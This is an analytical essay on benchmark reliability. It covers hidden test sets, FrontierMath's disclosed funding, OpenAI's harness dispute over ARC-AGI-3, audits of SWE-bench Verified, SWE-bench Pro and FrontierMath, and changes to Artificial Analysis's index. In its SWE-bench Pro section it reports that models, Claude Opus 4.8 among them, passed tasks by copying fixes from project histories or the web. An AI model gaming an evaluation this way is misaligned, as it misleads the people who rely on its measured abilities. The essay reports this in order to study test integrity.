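ARC Prize concludes that hidden questions now have to differ in kind from the public examples. It checked the games in ARC-AGI-3 for this, treating two as too similar if one program could solve both while being less than half as long as two separate programs. When the test came out in March 2026, leading systems scored below 1%. The low scores don't measure how much practice had inflated the older ones, because ARC-AGI-3 also requires abilities that the earlier puzzles did not, such as exploring and working out a goal.

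Small gaps between public and hidden scores are also hard to interpret. *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (2026) describes a system that scored 76.1% on the 120 public puzzles used to tune it and 72.9% on the semi-private ones. The paper reasonably takes this as a sign of limited overfitting. But with 120 puzzles in each set, the margin of error on the difference is about 11 points, so the system could be more overfitted than the scores suggest, or not overfitted at all.

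### Who paid for FrontierMath

FrontierMath is a benchmark of new, unpublished mathematics problems collected by Epoch AI. In December 2024 OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored just over 25% on the benchmark, while earlier models such as GPT-4 had scored under 2%. Because the problems were unpublished, readers could reasonably assume that no developer had seen them.

OpenAI had paid for the benchmark and had access to much of it. Meyer (2025), in *‘Manipulative and disgraceful’: OpenAI’s critics seize on math benchmarking scandal*, reports that Epoch AI did not disclose the funding until the day OpenAI presented o3. A contractor for Epoch AI then complained online that mathematicians who wrote problems for the benchmark had not known about OpenAI's involvement. Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch AI's associate director, apologised and said the contract had prevented earlier disclosure. He confirmed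 that OpenAI had "a large fraction" of the problems and solutions. OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on them, and Epoch AI kept a separate holdout set that OpenAI had not seen, to check the model's ability independently.

None of this shows that OpenAI trained o3 on the problems. OpenAI had not answered Fortune's question about that when Meyer's article appeared. But a developer that promises not to train on the problems can still study them, then collect training material on the same topics or choose the version of the model that solves the most. The critic Gary Marcus was right to ask OpenAI whether it had used the problems directly or indirectly.

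The holdout protects better than the promise, because a model trained on the shared problems should do noticeably better on those than on the holdout. How well it protects depends on its size. With 50 problems, for example, a score of 25% would have a margin of error of about 12 points, so the comparison would expose wholesale memorisation but not a modest advantage.

The late disclosure caused a separate problem. OpenAI's access was a weakness of the test whatever o3 scored, and people could have decided in advance how much to discount a result from the company that paid for the problems. Instead they learned about the access after o3's impressive score, when OpenAI's admirers had a reason to downplay it and its critics to emphasize it. Epoch AI could have avoided this by refusing a contract that kept the funding secret, or by publishing, before any model was tested, a list of who had paid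 and who could see which problems.

### What secrecy leaves unsolved

A hidden test set removes one excuse for rejecting a high score, but a developer can still reject a low one by calling the test artificial or irrelevant to customers. It can also object that the questions may be faulty and that outsiders can't check them, which will sometimes be true. FutureHouse could audit Humanity's Last Exam only because the questions were public. FrontierMath's unpublished problems also turned out to contain errors, but outsiders could not audit them.

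Benchmark makers can reduce this problem by publishing part of the test. *GUIGuard-Bench* releases a public set with its prompts and scoring scripts, and asks evaluators to report private scores separately and record the exact version of everything they used. Outsiders can then check the public questions and the scoring for faults, although the private questions may have faults of their own. A maker can also commit to a date for publishing the rest. Zhang and colleagues promised to release GSM1k once three unrelated open models reached 95% on it, or in June 2025 at the latest. They also held back a few finished problems in case the ones they sent to developers' servers leaked.

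A complaint about a hidden question often has to be settled before such a date. The maker could ask an independent expert to examine the question in confidence, or show it to the developer and then retire it. Since retiring questions uses up the test, the maker should write and check spares along with the originals, before the first score arrives.

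## Deciding whether a bad score is the test's fault or the system's

When a model fails a test that its developer expected it to pass, the model may lack the ability, or the test may be flawed. The score alone often can't show which. Philosophers of science have argued about the same problem for more than a century, because a scientist whose prediction fails can blame either the theory or the experiment.

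### Two missing planets

The physicist Pierre Duhem argued in 1906 that an experiment never tests one hypothesis by itself. To predict where a planet will appear, an astronomer needs a theory of how planets move and assumptions about the telescope and about which other bodies are near enough to affect the planet's path. If the prediction fails, at least one of these is wrong, but the astronomer can't tell which by logic alone. In 1951 the philosopher W. V. Quine extended the point to all our beliefs, arguing that people can keep any belief, whatever they observe, if they change enough of their others.

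We can predict a model's score from the claim that it can repair software only if we also assume that the tasks have solutions, the harness gives the model what it needs, and the grader accepts every correct answer. A developer can defend the claim against any low score by dropping one of these assumptions.

Sometimes it is right to keep a theory when an observation contradicts it. In the 1840s Uranus was straying from the path that Newton's theory predicted. The astronomer Urbain Le Verrier kept the theory, supposed that an unknown planet was pulling on Uranus, and calculated where it must be. In 1846 observers in Berlin found Neptune within one degree of that position. Le Verrier later proposed another unseen planet, Vulcan, to explain an oddity in Mercury's orbit. Nobody confirmed that Vulcan existed, and in 1915 Einstein's general relativity accounted for Mercury's orbit without it.

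The philosopher Imre Lakatos judged a change made to save a theory by whether it predicted something new and whether at least some of its new predictions came true. Le Verrier's proposed planets, Neptune and Vulcan, both met the first condition, but only Neptune met the second. A developer who blames the harness for a bad score can meet the first condition by predicting how much the score will rise once the harness is fixed. A developer who only calls the test artificial has predicted nothing, so no later result can count against the complaint.

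### How much blame the test can take

Before anyone has investigated, an evaluator still has to decide what to believe, and here a calculation helps. Suppose the evaluator starts with a probability of 0.70 that the model has the ability and 0.80 that the test is valid, and treats the two as independent. An able model passes a valid test with probability 0.9, and a model without the ability passes with probability 0.1. On an invalid test, either kind of model passes with probability 0.3. In 1,000 such cases, the evaluator should expect these results:

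| Model and test | Cases | Passes | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Able model, valid test | 560 | 504 | 56 |
| Unable model, valid test | 240 | 24 | 216 |
| Able model, invalid test | 140 | 42 | 98 |
| Unable model, invalid test | 60 | 18 | 42 |
| Total | 1,000 | 588 | 412 |

The test was valid in 272 of the 412 failures, so after a failure the evaluator's confidence in the test should fall from 0.80 to 0.66. The model had the ability in 154 of them, so confidence in the ability should fall from 0.70 to 0.37. After a pass, confidence should rise to 0.90 in the test and 0.93 in the ability.

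An evaluator can therefore reasonably trust a test somewhat less because a promising model failed it, but must also lose confidence in the model, and in this example loses far more confidence in the model than in the test. A developer that blames only the test keeps its confidence in the model at 0.70 after a failure, though it would have raised it to 0.93 after a pass. Before the test, its expected confidence afterwards is 0.588 × 0.93 + 0.412 × 0.70, or about 0.83. This is incoherent because the expected value should equal its present confidence of 0.70, as it does when confidence falls to the correct figure of 0.37 after a failure.

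If engineers then prove that the test was invalid, only the 140 failures on invalid tests remain relevant. The model had the ability in 98 of them, so confidence in the ability returns to 0.70. It doesn't rise above the starting level because an invalid test gives no information about the model. If the engineers instead prove that the test was valid, confidence drops to 0.21. The investigation is worthwhile because the two results lead to such different estimates, but a developer that only suspects a fault can't yet claim the 0.70.

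A sceptic who starts with a 0.30 probability that the model has the ability, and then sees it pass, should raise that to about 0.70. The sceptic should also trust the test slightly more (0.82, up from 0.80), because invalid tests in this example mostly produce failures, so a pass is weak evidence that the test was working. To reject the pass, the sceptic needs evidence of a fault that produces passes, such as leaked answers or a lenient grader.

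If a test has some chance of being valid, and models with the tested ability do better on valid tests than models without it, then a failure has to lower confidence that the model has the ability. This holds even though evaluators can seldom put exact numbers on these probabilities.

### The rules ARC Prize set for its games

The best-documented recent dispute of this kind is about ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize's benchmark of unfamiliar games. ARC Prize published its testing rules when it launched the benchmark in March 2026. OpenAI objected to the rules and ran an experiment to support its objection, and ARC Prize later tested a new model both ways.

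In each game, the model receives a grid of coloured cells and no instructions, and takes one action at a time. Its score on a level is the human baseline number of actions divided by the model's number, squared, so a model that takes 100 actions where the baseline is 10 gets 1%. Later levels count for more. A model that forgets what it has learned and has to explore again therefore scores much lower.

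According to *ARC-AGI-3*, every model in the official tests would get the same short prompt and no tools from ARC Prize. The harness would carry each full reply over to the next turn, so the model could write notes for later turns. ARC Prize ruled out harnesses built for the games because it wanted to measure the model, not the ingenuity of the people who prepared it. It also promised never to report official scores on the 25 public games, because they are easier than the hidden ones and developers can study them.

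ARC Prize had some evidence for banning special harnesses. It had hired researchers to build harnesses around three of the public games, then tested them on the full public set. In a variant of one game, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% without a harness and 97.1% with one from Duke University. In another game, it scored 0% with or without the harness. ARC Prize concluded that gains from such harnesses do not carry over to new games, and that the interface format was not what limited the models. The evidence for the second conclusion is weaker, because the Duke result shows that the model could read the grid and choose actions, but not how well models would do if they could remember their own reasoning.

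### OpenAI's two settings

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on the hidden games, then the record. The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* called the score "scandalous", though it was otherwise full of praise for such models. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 then scored 30.2%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*. OpenAI published its objection a few days later, on 29 July 2026.

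OpenAI writes in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that it was puzzled because Sol had beaten Pokémon FireRed and a challenge in a card game released after its training data ended. Sol had used other harnesses for those games, but its success was still a good reason to suspect the test. OpenAI's staff looked at records of Sol's attempts, as ARC Prize had done for two earlier models in *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, and found two problems.

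Sol reasons in private messages before it gives a visible reply, and the official harness discarded these messages after every action. Sol still had its past moves and some brief notes, but not the reasoning behind them, so it had to work out the game again each turn. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters, so in long games Sol lost its early moves too.

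OpenAI changed both settings so that the private messages were kept (retained reasoning) and long conversations were summarised instead of losing their beginnings (compaction). Sol scored 13.3% on the public games with the official harness. With the two changes, it scored 38.3% and produced about a sixth as much text. OpenAI uses the same settings in its own products and offers them to customers.

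By Lakatos's standard this was a respectable rescue, because OpenAI named a cause, removed it, and got a much higher score. However, it measured the gain on the public games, where Sol scored higher even with the official harness (13.3%, against 7.8% on the hidden games). The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compared Sol's 38.3% on the public games with Opus 5's 30.2% on the hidden ones. If the new settings had raised Sol's score on the hidden games by the same factor, it would have reached about 22%, still behind Opus 5, though that is only a guess.

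The Decoder also raises the possibility that ARC Prize tested Sol through an older type of interface, without features that Anthropic's interface already had. If so, even the official comparison between Sol and Opus 5 was not quite like for like, which could help OpenAI's case.

François Chollet, who designed ARC-AGI-3 and co-founded ARC Prize, accepted much of the objection. He would allow general settings that every customer could use and that a developer had not created for the benchmark. He still ruled out harnesses that were custom-made for the benchmark or contained knowledge of its format. He acknowledged "a potential parity issue" if developers used different settings, but considered this acceptable if testers clearly reported the settings and the cost.

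This could look like a tester changing its rules under pressure from a large company, but Chollet's reply kept to one of the two reasons ARC Prize had given for the March rules. That reason was to exclude help designed for its games. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reports Chollet's argument that a true AGI shouldn't need task-specific guidance from people. A general memory setting is not that kind of help, and the human players could also remember what they had been thinking a moment earlier. The other reason was to compare all models on the same terms, with the same prompt and no tools. Chollet's reply gave up part of that purpose, as he concedes in his remark about parity.

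### One model under two harnesses

On 3 September ARC Prize published results for OpenAI's next model, GPT-6 Astra, on the hidden games. It ran Astra with its standard harness, which carries forward only the notes the model writes, and with the Provider Adapter, which preserves private reasoning and uses compaction. It also varied the reasoning effort.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
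|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

These results support OpenAI's objection better than its own experiment did, because an outside tester measured the gain in a different model and on games OpenAI had not used to develop the fix. The adapter runs were also cheaper, at about $19,000 for the 99.9% score compared with about $26,000 for the 62.7% score.

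The cause is less clear than OpenAI's explanation suggests. With the standard harness, Astra did better with no reasoning effort than with low effort. This fits the explanation, since a model that does no private reasoning has none for the harness to discard. But the adapter also raised the score with no reasoning effort by more than 60 points, even though there should have been little or no private reasoning to preserve. Compaction, or some other difference between the harnesses, must account for most of that gain. OpenAI's July post gives a score only for the two changes together, so we can't tell from it how much each contributed.

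OpenAI launched Astra the same day and announced in *GPT-6 Astra* that the model "saturates ARC-AGI-3". A table listed Astra's 99.9% beside 7.8% for Sol and 30.2% for Opus 5. A footnote disclosed that Astra had run with OpenAI's harness and two changed settings. The other two scores came from the standard harness. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how the press, including TNW in its own launch coverage, repeated the comparison between 99.9% and 7.8%. On the standard harness, Astra scored 62.7% to Sol's 7.8%. The new model therefore accounts for about 55 of the 92 points between Astra's headline score and Sol's, and the change of harness accounts for about 37.

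Some reporters correctly led with the standard score on the day of the launch, as Buntz (2026) did in *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter*.

In July OpenAI argued that 7.8% understated Sol's ability because the harness discarded its reasoning. In September, when a low score for Sol made Astra look better, OpenAI printed the same 7.8% as Sol's result. Its objection was correct, but if that justified testing Astra with the new settings, it was also a reason not to put 7.8% next to Astra's score. OpenAI could have printed Astra's 62.7% in that row, or asked ARC Prize to run Sol with the adapter too.

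The 99.9% is still useful. ARC Prize distinguishes between how models compare under the same minimal conditions and how well a model performs with the memory features its developer designed for it. A customer who plans to use Astra through OpenAI's service should care more about the second, which is what the 99.9% measures. Someone who wants to know whether Astra is better than Opus 5 needs the scores from the same minimal conditions, 62.7% and 30.2%.

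Some criticism of Astra's score was also careless. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* calls the adapter "inaccessible to rival developers", but according to TNW it uses documented features that any developer can call. A rival can't run its own model on OpenAI's service, but it can build similar features for its own customers. TNW adds that Opus 5 cleared every level with a harness built by Nvidia, so Opus 5 could do better than 30.2% with help.

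### Puzzles that nobody could solve

An earlier dispute involved a plainer kind of fault. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, published in June 2025, Apple researchers tested reasoning models on puzzles that they could make harder one step at a time. In one, the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. A stack of n disks takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so five disks take 31 and ten take 1,023. In another, River Crossing, pairs of people must cross a river in a small boat under rules about who may be left with whom. Above a certain puzzle size, the models' accuracy fell to zero. Many sceptics welcomed the paper as proof that such models do not really reason.

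Alex Lawsen replied within days in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, naming Anthropic's Claude Opus as his co-author. He reported that River Crossing has no solution for six or more pairs when the boat holds only three people, as it did in Apple's larger puzzles. The researchers had marked models as failing puzzles that nobody could solve. Lawsen also argued that the longest Tower of Hanoi solutions would exceed the models' output limit. He later said he had written the reply partly as a joke and that it contained mistakes, but the impossible puzzles were a real fault in the test.

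That fault accounts only for the failures on impossible puzzles. Apple's paper also reported that Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed River Crossing with three pairs, which has a solution in 11 moves. The objection about length also explains only some of the failures. At roughly ten tokens a move, a ten-disk solution takes about 10,000 tokens, well within the 64,000 that Apple allowed, yet accuracy had already collapsed by around ten disks. The limit becomes a serious obstacle only at around 13 disks, which take 8,191 moves.

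A later replication, *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), tested both objections. When it used only solvable River Crossing puzzles, models solved some with more than 100 pairs. In the Tower of Hanoi, models still had trouble at around eight disks, even when they could answer a few moves at a time. So Lawsen's objection to River Crossing held up well, but output length explained only part of the difficulty with the Tower of Hanoi. Someone who accepted or rejected the Apple paper as a whole would have been wrong about one of the two puzzles.

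### Checking an objection

Readers can ask four questions of anyone who blames a test for a low score. The table applies them to OpenAI's objection and to Lawsen's complaint about River Crossing.

| Question | OpenAI on the ARC-AGI-3 harness | Lawsen on River Crossing |
|---|---|---|
| Did the objector raise it before the score? | Not publicly | No |
| Would it apply to a pass? | Yes, but OpenAI did not apply it to Sol's old score when it launched Astra | Yes, since a "pass" on an impossible puzzle would prove that the grader was broken |
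| Does it predict a measurable change? | Yes, and ARC Prize's test of Astra bore it out | Yes, and the replication bore it out |
| Does every model get the fix? | Not in OpenAI's launch table | Yes, if researchers remove the impossible puzzles for everyone |

The timing of an objection is better evidence about the objector than about the test. ARC Prize published its rules in March, but OpenAI's post came out in late July, just after a rival took the record. Chollet mentioned "a lot of back and forth with OpenAI" over compaction, so the company may have complained privately much earlier, though outsiders can't check when. A late objection can also be correct. The River Crossing puzzles were impossible from the start, no matter who noticed or when. A developer that wants people to believe its objections should publish them when the rules come out, before it has a score to defend.

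It can be hard to judge whether an objection would also apply to a pass, because some faults can only lower scores. A model that succeeds despite losing its memory deserves more credit, so its developer has no reason to discount the success. For such faults, it is more useful to check whether the developer treats other low scores the same way. A developer that blames the harness for its own model's failure should also blame it when a rival's model fails under that harness, or when its own older model scores poorly as the baseline in a launch table.

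Other faults can only raise scores, so people who welcome a high score need to address them. Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format of ARC-AGI-3 became public, so it could have trained the model on similar games. If that explained the high score, the improvement should shrink on less familiar games. The Decoder's article on Opus 5 cites a test of this by Guanghan Ning, who runs a private benchmark of interactive puzzles called Witness. Opus 5 improved on its predecessor by much less on Witness than on ARC-AGI-3. It stated the hidden rules of a puzzle with common mechanics before making a move, but it did worse than the older model in a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning thinks this pattern fits training on games like those in ARC-AGI-3, though his benchmark can't show what Anthropic trained it on.

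A higher score after a fix does not by itself prove that the test was at fault, because extra help can raise scores on a sound test too. The Duke harness raised the score from 0% to 97.1% in one game and made no difference in another. An objector should state in advance which tasks the fix will help and which it will not. For example, if dropped messages were part of Sol's problem, compaction should help in long games and do nothing in games too short to reach the 175,000-character limit. Someone else should run the comparison on tasks that the objector did not use to find the fix.

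Giving every model the same fix can be impossible, since each developer stores private reasoning in its own way. ARC Prize therefore lets models use their developers' own general features and reports those scores separately on its *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*. According to Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, by December OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 100% with an adapter and 70.3% under the standard harness, while Google's Gemini 4 Argon had scored 97.5% and 49.8%. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led the standard ranking with 81.2%. Readers still have to compare scores from the same harness. Anyone who compared Astra's 100% with Fable's 81.2% would conclude that Astra was well ahead, although it was 11 points behind under the standard harness.

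## Checking a benchmark for errors and retiring it

A developer that suspects a benchmark scores its model unfairly will usually start by reading the tasks the model failed. The developer may well find errors in them, but checking only the failed tasks can raise the model's score even if the benchmark was accurate overall.

Suppose a benchmark has 500 tasks and its grader marks a model right on 350 of them, or 70%. The grader has rejected 30 correct solutions and accepted 30 wrong ones. If the staff regrade only the 150 failures, they find the 30 correct solutions, and the score rises to 380 out of 500, or 76%. If they regrade only the passes, they find the 30 wrong solutions, and the score falls to 320, or 64%. If they regrade everything, they find both sets of errors, and the score stays at 70%.

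Each correction here is right, but the developer's 76% is too high by the share of tasks that the model passed undeservedly. Nobody can know whether that share is zero without checking the passes.

### How to run a fair audit

An audit that could lower a score as easily as raise it needs six steps:

1. **Define a fault before opening any task.** "The tests require a function name that the task never mentions" is a usable criterion, but "unfair" is not. The list must include faults that let wrong solutions pass. The two reviews of Humanity's Last Exam got different error rates partly because they counted different things as errors.
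2. **Check every task, or draw tasks at random.** If 12 of 100 randomly drawn tasks are faulty, the rate for the whole benchmark is probably between 6% and 18%, which is enough to decide whether a full check is worth the money.
3. **Choose reviewers with no stake in the result.** This rules out employees of any developer on the leaderboard, and also the benchmark's makers.
4. **Hide which models passed.** Reviewers should see passes and failures mixed together, without the model's name or the grader's verdict.
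5. **Rescore every model.** This is cheap if the maker has stored the models' solutions, since only the grading has to be repeated.
6. **Publish the old and new versions side by side.** Readers can then see which models gained.

The fourth step has a precedent in physics, described by the psychologist Robert MacCoun and the Nobel Prize-winning physicist Saul Perlmutter in *Blind analysis: Hide results to seek the truth* (*Nature*, 2015). They wrote that new estimates of physical constants used to be closer to the published values than measurement error should have allowed. Physicists looked for mistakes in a surprising value until it changed, but stopped looking once they got the value they expected.

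In one form of blind analysis, a computer adds a secret number to the measurements. The team can still see whether a detector has failed or whether two runs agree, so it can discard bad data and repair its software. But it can't see whether any of these decisions brings the result closer to the one it hopes for. Once the team agrees that the analysis is finished, it removes the secret number and publishes the result, whatever it is. The team can still correct mistakes found later, but it should say that it made the corrections after seeing the result.

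A benchmark auditor can hide model names and verdicts instead of using a secret number. Mahoney's referees were harsher when they disliked the results, so reviewers who don't know whose solution they are reading have less reason to be harsh. The blinding will be imperfect because an engineer may recognise a model's coding style, so the auditor should also finalise the full list of corrections before anyone calculates a new score.

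### SWE-bench Verified and the ceiling

SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 problems from open-source Python projects. A model reads a bug report and edits the code, and it passes if the edited code passes all of a set of hidden tests taken from the project's own fix. In 2024, OpenAI had three engineers review each of 1,699 problems from an older benchmark and kept these 500.

In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently over 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and another team rechecked every fault they reported. The reviewers found serious faults in 82 problems (59.4%). In 49 of these, the tests required details that the task never mentioned, such as a function called `get_annotation`.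 In another 26, the tests checked for features that the task didn't describe. For example, one project's fix had addressed three separate issues, and the tests covered all three, but the task described only one.

The 59.4% figure applies only to the 138 problems the audit covered. The 82 faulty ones are 16.4% of the benchmark's 500 problems, and the audit did not cover the other 362. Tests that reject correct solutions should be rarer among those 362, because o3 solved them reliably, but those problems would also have most of the tests that accept wrong solutions.

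OpenAI did check some passes in another way. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and on one of them its reasoning included details from the software's later release notes. OpenAI then used GPT-5 to question three models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about the tasks. All three could reproduce parts of some original repairs or task descriptions from memory. A company that only wanted a higher score would have left this out, because it counts against OpenAI's own passes. OpenAI also did not use the audit to claim a corrected score, so the sample of failures did not inflate its score.

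OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures were caused by the models or by the benchmark. This question matters more when scores are high, because faulty tests then cause a larger share of the failures. If the tests for 10 of 100 tasks reject every correct solution, a model that can solve 30% of the tasks will pass about 27, and the faulty tests will account for only 3 of its 73 failures. A model that can solve 95% will pass about 85, with nearly two-thirds of its failures due to the faulty tests. On SWE-bench Verified, the best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. If all 82 faulty problems were unsolvable, no model could have scored above 83.6%.

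The decision was also convenient for OpenAI. It does not name the leading model, which scored 80.9%, but Anthropic had announced that score for Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, while OpenAI had announced 80.0% for GPT-5.2. OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, where it had claimed the industry's best score for GPT-5.3-Codex earlier in the same month.

I don't read much into the lost lead, which was under one point on a test with a margin of error of more than three. The faults are also real regardless of who was ahead, and rivals can check OpenAI's examples because the tasks are public. Convenience better explains the choice of replacement. OpenAI had checked SWE-bench Pro for contamination and found less of it, but recommended the benchmark before auditing its tests.

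### SWE-bench Pro and the passes nobody earned

OpenAI later carried out that audit, using a better method than in February, and withdrew the recommendation in July 2026. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the 731 public tasks are broken. An automated filter read the instructions, the tests and the models' attempts for every task and flagged 286. AI agents built on OpenAI's Codex then investigated the flagged tasks, and a researcher made the final judgement that 200 were broken (27.4% of the 731). Separately, five engineers reviewed each flagged task, and they judged 249 to be broken (34.1%).

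The engineers judged each task from its description, tests and reference solution before they could see the filter's analysis or the record of a model's attempt. This is close to blind analysis, although they could see that the filter had flagged the task. The list of faults also included tests that check too little to catch incomplete repairs. The engineers considered this the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, while the agents considered it the main fault in 4.1%.

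No engineer reviewed the 445 tasks the filter didn't flag, so faults the filter missed stayed in the benchmark. OpenAI could have estimated how many by having the engineers review a random sample of 50 of those tasks, mixed in with the flagged ones.

A model can still pass a task counted as "broken". The best score on the benchmark had reached 80.3%, or about 587 tasks. If 200 tasks are broken, only 531 are sound, so the leading model must have passed at least 56 broken ones. By the engineers' count, it passed at least 105. Some of these passes may be fair, since a model can guess an unstated requirement, but others probably came from tests that check too little.

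Models can also pass a sound task without solving it. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models, had already dropped SWE-bench Pro because some models copied solutions from the projects' stored histories. According to Hyrax (2026), a software vendor's blog, an audit by Cursor, which makes a coding tool and its own models, found that in 63% of its passes Claude Opus 4.8 had looked up the fix in the project's history or on the web. When Cursor blocked both routes, the model's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%.

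These figures are second-hand, and Cursor competes with Anthropic, though its own model's score reportedly fell by a similar amount. A model that copies an answer may still be able to solve the task itself. If 63% of the successes were copied, copying accounted for about 55 points of the score, but blocking it lowered the score by only 14, so the model could apparently solve most of those tasks without help. An audit limited to failures would have missed the copying.

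OpenAI does not say which model scored 80.3%, so it is hard to tell who lost most when OpenAI withdrew its support for the benchmark. Claude Opus 5, which led the published scores in August, came out after the audit. The withdrawal was at least embarrassing for OpenAI, which had been recommending the benchmark for five months. OpenAI also did not rescore the models on the sound tasks, so readers can't tell whether the faults affected the ranking.

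### The FrontierMath corrections

Epoch AI followed more of the procedure when it corrected FrontierMath. On 11 May 2026, its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* carried a notice that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch AI promised new scores once people had checked the flagged problems.

Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reports the outcome of the FrontierMath audit, published on 12 June. Epoch AI corrected 135 problems and removed 12, or 42% of the original 350 in total. It kept the old version available and began rescoring notable models on the new one. Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, a collection of Epoch AI's posts, reports that all scores rose and that rankings stayed broadly similar.

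OpenAI may have had an interest in the corrections. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* says that OpenAI commissioned and owns 300 of the questions and has the solutions to all but 50 of them. A funder with that access could report only the errors that hurt its own models. Reviewing every problem reduces this risk, and the result did not favour OpenAI. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* reports that Anthropic's new model scored 88% on the corrected top tier, against about 75% for OpenAI's. Epoch AI announced its review a month before Anthropic released Fable 5, so the review can't have been a reaction to that score.

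The corrections also mattered most for the strongest models. In the top tier, Epoch AI corrected 12 of 50 problems and removed 7. If the grader had rejected correct answers to all 19, a perfect mathematician would have scored 62%, and the scores might not have shown the difference between Fable 5 and GPT-5.5.

Earlier conclusions drawn from the benchmark now look weaker too. Epoch AI had run GPT-5 on the easier tiers 32 times to see how many of the problems it could solve. The model solved 46% of them at least once, and each doubling of the number of attempts added fewer solved problems than the one before. Some of this apparent limit on the model's ability was probably due to errors in the answer key.

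Random checking had not prevented any of this. In an earlier description of the benchmark, Epoch AI reported that second reviews of a random sample had found errors in about 1 problem in 20. The later review found them in more than 8 in 20. The two reviews may have covered different problems and counted different things as errors, but the most likely reason for most of the gap is that the earlier reviewers missed many errors. These problems can take a specialist hours or days to solve. A random sample gives an unbiased estimate only of the errors its reviewers can find.

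AI reviewers can work through such problems much faster, and OpenAI thinks they have made it practical to find faults that used to be too costly to look for. But they could introduce their own bias. An AI reviewer is likely to flag a problem when its own answer differs from the official one. If it makes the same mistake as the answer key, the error stays in, and a better model that answers correctly is marked wrong. Using reviewers built on several developers' models would reduce this risk, as would having people check a random sample of the problems no reviewer flagged.

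### An index rebuilt in launch week

Changing the mix of tests can alter a ranking as much as correcting the answers. Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index combines about ten benchmarks into one score. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, TNW reported that it scored 61 on the index, the same as the older GPT-5.6 Sol and five points below Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. Some users thought Astra was obviously better than Sol and concluded that the index was wrong.

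On 4 September, the day after the launch, Artificial Analysis (2026) released version 4.2 of the index, in which Astra was 4 points ahead of Sol. In version 4.3, a few days later, Astra was 6 points ahead of Sol and tied with Fable 5.1 at 53.

Artificial Analysis does not mention the complaints about Astra in its own account. The company says it had been building parts of version 5 for months and had held changes back to keep the index stable during major launches, then brought some forward because models were improving so quickly. Its stated aims were harder, more realistic tasks, and more private questions, to make the index harder to game. The company also wrote in its version 4.3 announcement that each change "stands on its own merits".

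Readers can use the published weights to check whether the changes favored Astra or Sol. The table compares the weights that Artificial Analysis gave for version 4.1 in June with those for version 4.3. It covers the tests on which TNW reported that Astra did clearly better or worse than Sol.

| Test | Astra compared with Sol at launch | Weight in June | Weight in version 4.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval-AA (paid professional tasks) | Worse | 20% | 10% |
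| τ³-Banking (customer support) | Worse | 14% | Removed |
| SciCode (scientific programming) | Worse | 8% | 10% |
| AA-LCR (reasoning over long documents) | Worse | 6% | 5% |
| AA-Briefcase (long office projects) | Better | Not included | 15% |
| AA-Omniscience (avoiding false answers) | Better | 4% | 5% |

Tests on which Astra had done worse than Sol fell from 48% of the index to 25%, and tests on which it had done better rose from 4% to 20%. Artificial Analysis also changed how it graded two of the tests on which Astra had done worse. It corrected the answer key for AA-LCR and stopped SciCode's grader from failing correct but slow code.

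There are good reasons for many of these changes. A grader that fails correct code is faulty no matter who wrote the code. Artificial Analysis dropped GPQA because it was saturated, and gave SciCode more weight although Astra had done badly on it. It had also revised the index in June and again in August, before anyone outside OpenAI could have compared Astra with Sol. The pattern in the table could have arisen without anyone trying to help Astra, because a company that wants longer and harder tasks will tend to add tests on which the newest models do well.

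But the company chose these weights when it already knew how Astra scored on most of the tests, so outsiders can't rule out that the awkward tie influenced the choice. The company could have prevented this suspicion by publishing a dated list of the planned changes and weights before the launch. It could still publish the leading models' scores after each separate change, which would show whether Astra gained mainly from the repaired graders or from the new weights.

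### Deciding in advance when to retire a test

Benchmark makers can avoid such disputes by stating in advance what would make them change or abandon the test. *Deprecating Benchmarks* (San Joaquin, Gipiškis and colleagues, 2025) recommends that makers write a retirement plan when they create a benchmark. It lists seven reasons to retire one: saturation, contamination, a high rate of wrong answers, badly balanced questions, tasks that no longer matter, assumptions that no longer hold, and labels whose meaning has changed.

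A benchmark's maker can retire only part of it. San Joaquin and colleagues cite a finding that 57% of the virology questions checked in MMLU had errors, compared with about 6.5% across the whole exam. The maker could withdraw the virology questions and keep the rest. Whoever retires a test should publish a report giving the evidence, the date the decision takes effect, any replacement, and instructions for interpreting old scores. Each version of the benchmark should have its own number, so that nobody compares scores across versions by accident.

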